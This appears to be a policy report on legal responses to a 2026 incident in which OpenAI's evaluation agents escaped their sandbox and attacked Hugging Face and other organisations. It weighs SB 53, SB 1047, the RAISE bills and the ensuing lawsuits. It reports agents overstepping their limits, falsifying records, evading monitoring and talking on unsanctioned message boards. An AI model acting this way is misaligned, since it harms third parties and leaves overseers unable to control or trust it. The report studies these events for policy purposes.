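On August 10, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by Mission Local.

If Snow meant the harm threshold, the answer is right for three of the four categories but does not address the deception clause, which has no such threshold. Snow may instead have used the word more loosely to mean all the law's conditions. The office gave its answer 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings on falsified records.

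California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on July 20, so any report was due by about August 4. If it discovered the falsified records later, it could argue for a later deadline. Outsiders cannot easily check when OpenAI learned what, because METR and Redwood agreed to leave the company's own investigation out of their work.

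Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. This means legislators had written the thresholds for models that did not exist yet. She also said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". By then, six months had passed since the Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI, which Nolan reported in February, and no official had publicly said whether the group was right.

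Her doubt is hard for outsiders to settle because a company that complies fully may have nothing to report, and so may one that interprets its duties too narrowly. Large developers send the state summaries of risk from internal use, but these are exempt from public-records requests. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, answered the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That supports amending the law, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether companies have followed it so far.

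### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right if he meant that the bill would have required the incident to be reported.

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, listed several kinds of safety incident, and the attack fits at least two. One was a model autonomously engaging in behavior other than at a user's request. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack a set of practice targets, and they attacked a real company while recognizing that this was not their task. Another was the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The agents escaped the sandbox, and the monitoring did not alert anyone. Neither category excluded evaluations.

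The model also had to have cost more than $100 million to train, which is likely for models this capable, and the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. The escape arguably did increase that risk, because agents with access to the internet and another company's servers are more dangerous than the same agents in a sandbox. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed a danger without increasing it, because the models were just as capable the day before, but most lawyers would probably have advised the company to report.

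The claim is weaker if it means that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The bill barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but OpenAI had not released its research model. It also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but OpenAI's problem was that it didn't know its agents had escaped. The yearly outside audits might have found weaknesses in the sandbox or the monitoring, but might also have missed them, since the flaw the agents used was previously unknown.

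Under SB 1047, a report on the attack would not have reached the state much before the public heard about it, because OpenAI announced its role a day after finding the evidence. The bill could have made more difference earlier. Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity that month. An agent sending messages that nobody asked for is acting autonomously, but it would have been harder to show that the messages increased the risk of a mass disaster than to show that the attack did, so the bill would have covered them less clearly.

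Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the first RAISE text, also told Mission Local that the veto was a mistake. He compared AI safety to national security, where officials plan their response before an attack. His first text listed nearly the same incidents as SB 1047 and would probably have covered the attack for the same reasons. Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna wants a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the reward-based training method he blames for the incident.

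### Other companies and other targets

Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Mission Local reports that the companies' AI systems gained unauthorized access to the production systems of outside organizations, meaning the computers those organizations use for their real work, and that SB 53 did not cover these cases either.

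The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits says that companies were reportedly investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of possible cases. Those numbers probably depend on what each company counted. The complaint's examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. Mission Local also says that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May.

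An unsupervised break-in at a health database is a cyberattack under the autonomous-crime clause, as the attack on Hugging Face was. It could expose thousands of patients' records without injuring anyone. Privacy isn't property in the ordinary sense, so even a severe loss of it might not count toward the threshold. The attempt on the university's library is further from the definition, because a failed attack may cause no loss.

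SB 53 would require a report of any of these events only if a model had deceived its developer in the way the deception clause describes. The clauses describe the behavior quite well, but without a required report, the state would have to learn about it from the companies' own announcements or from journalists.

### The lawsuits

Other states turned to more general laws. On August 3, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's office, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its records, demanded that it protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it can run them safely.

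California could not have used SB 53 to make that last demand, because the act does not prohibit any kind of test. A long halt would also make it harder for developers to find out whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, which is one of the risks their frameworks must address. The attorneys general partly recognized this, since they would let the tests resume under proper control.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued on November 16.

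The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites two laws. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second, a part of the Civil Code, lets public officials act against a public nuisance, roughly something that harms or endangers a whole community. The caption does not cite SB 53, and neither of the laws it cites requires 50 casualties or a loss of $1 billion.

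The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also describes a separate attack in which swarms of OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

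Some of these allegations resemble violations of SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, that failure would breach the act's duty to comply with the framework. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading, and SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 could matter to the case because the Unfair Competition Law generally lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute.

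OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If nobody was hurt, none of these episodes had to be reported under SB 53's "loss of control" category. But in the lawsuit, the allegation helps the state argue that OpenAI's testing is a continuing danger, whether or not anyone has been hurt yet.

The complaint also explains the attack differently from the two clauses, dismissing talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its tests. A court can therefore focus on the company's decisions without deciding whether a model evaded anyone's control. If the state proves that the attack was foreseeable, however, large developers will find it harder to leave similar attacks out of their risk assessments.

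Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants a court order against unfair practices, the return of money that people and organizations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The Associated Press adds that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. If a judge treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 for each defendant, much less than the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. A judge could count violations differently, but a court order to change how OpenAI works may well matter more than the penalties.

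OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his point about other labs, though a company can still be responsible for a danger its competitors also create. The state disputes that OpenAI has been open, alleging in its complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about.

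Four days before California sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits filed a case against five companies, also under the Unfair Competition Law. They want a court order and cite the companies' warnings as evidence. In a document filed with federal regulators that week, for example, Anthropic said a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover. Statements like that would also make it hard for a developer to argue to California that such a risk was not foreseeable or not material.

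### Proposals to change the law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin reports that the company wanted the act to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It proposed defining such an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

This definition has no harm threshold, and the word "could" means that an attack need not succeed. It would very likely have covered the attacks on Hugging Face and the Australian health database. But it applies only when a third party and confidential information are involved, so it would not cover agents that break into OpenAI's own systems or switch off its monitors, which are the most direct cases of a developer losing control of its models. OpenAI separately asked for stronger security throughout development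 so that models cannot get around internal controls. That could make such incidents rarer, but the state would not necessarily learn of those that still happened.

The table compares how SB 53 as it stands, the vetoed SB 1047 and OpenAI's proposed definition would apply to the events. The SB 1047 answers assume the models met its cost requirement.

| Event | Report due under SB 53? | Report due under SB 1047? | Within OpenAI's definition? |
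|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Only if the deception clause applies | Probably | Yes |
| Unsanctioned message boards in training from May | Probably not | Perhaps | No |
| Agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems | Only if the deception clause applies | Probably | No |
| Internal agents able to disable monitoring | Perhaps, if they did so deceptively | Perhaps | No |
| Access to the Australian health database | Only if the deception clause applies | Probably | Yes |
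| Hijacking of a German website | Only if the deception clause applies | Probably | Only if it put confidential information at risk |

METR's suggestion is broader than OpenAI's. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. The investigators would ask what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced those motives. Every event in the table could go into such a log. But METR addressed its proposal to companies, and the state would learn nothing from a log kept inside a company unless a law required the company to share it.

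California's lawmakers have been less specific. At their October hearing they promised a "comprehensive" package of AI bills, which might or might not change the two clauses. Newsom's recommendations in November included expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Expanded reporting could cover everything in the table if it included escapes that hurt nobody. A shutdown order would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack was over before OpenAI knew about it. It might have been useful afterward, if officials had thought OpenAI was resuming its tests too soon.

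A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would bring in state-licensed examiners and let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activity. An examiner with access to OpenAI's training records might have noticed the message boards in May, two months before the attack, depending on what the examiner was allowed to see and whether anyone at OpenAI recognized the boards as a problem. The power to seek a court order, like California's proposed shutdown power, could be used only after someone discovered the danger. Because New York's law covers only models with some link to the state, an examiner's authority over tests run in California could also be disputed.
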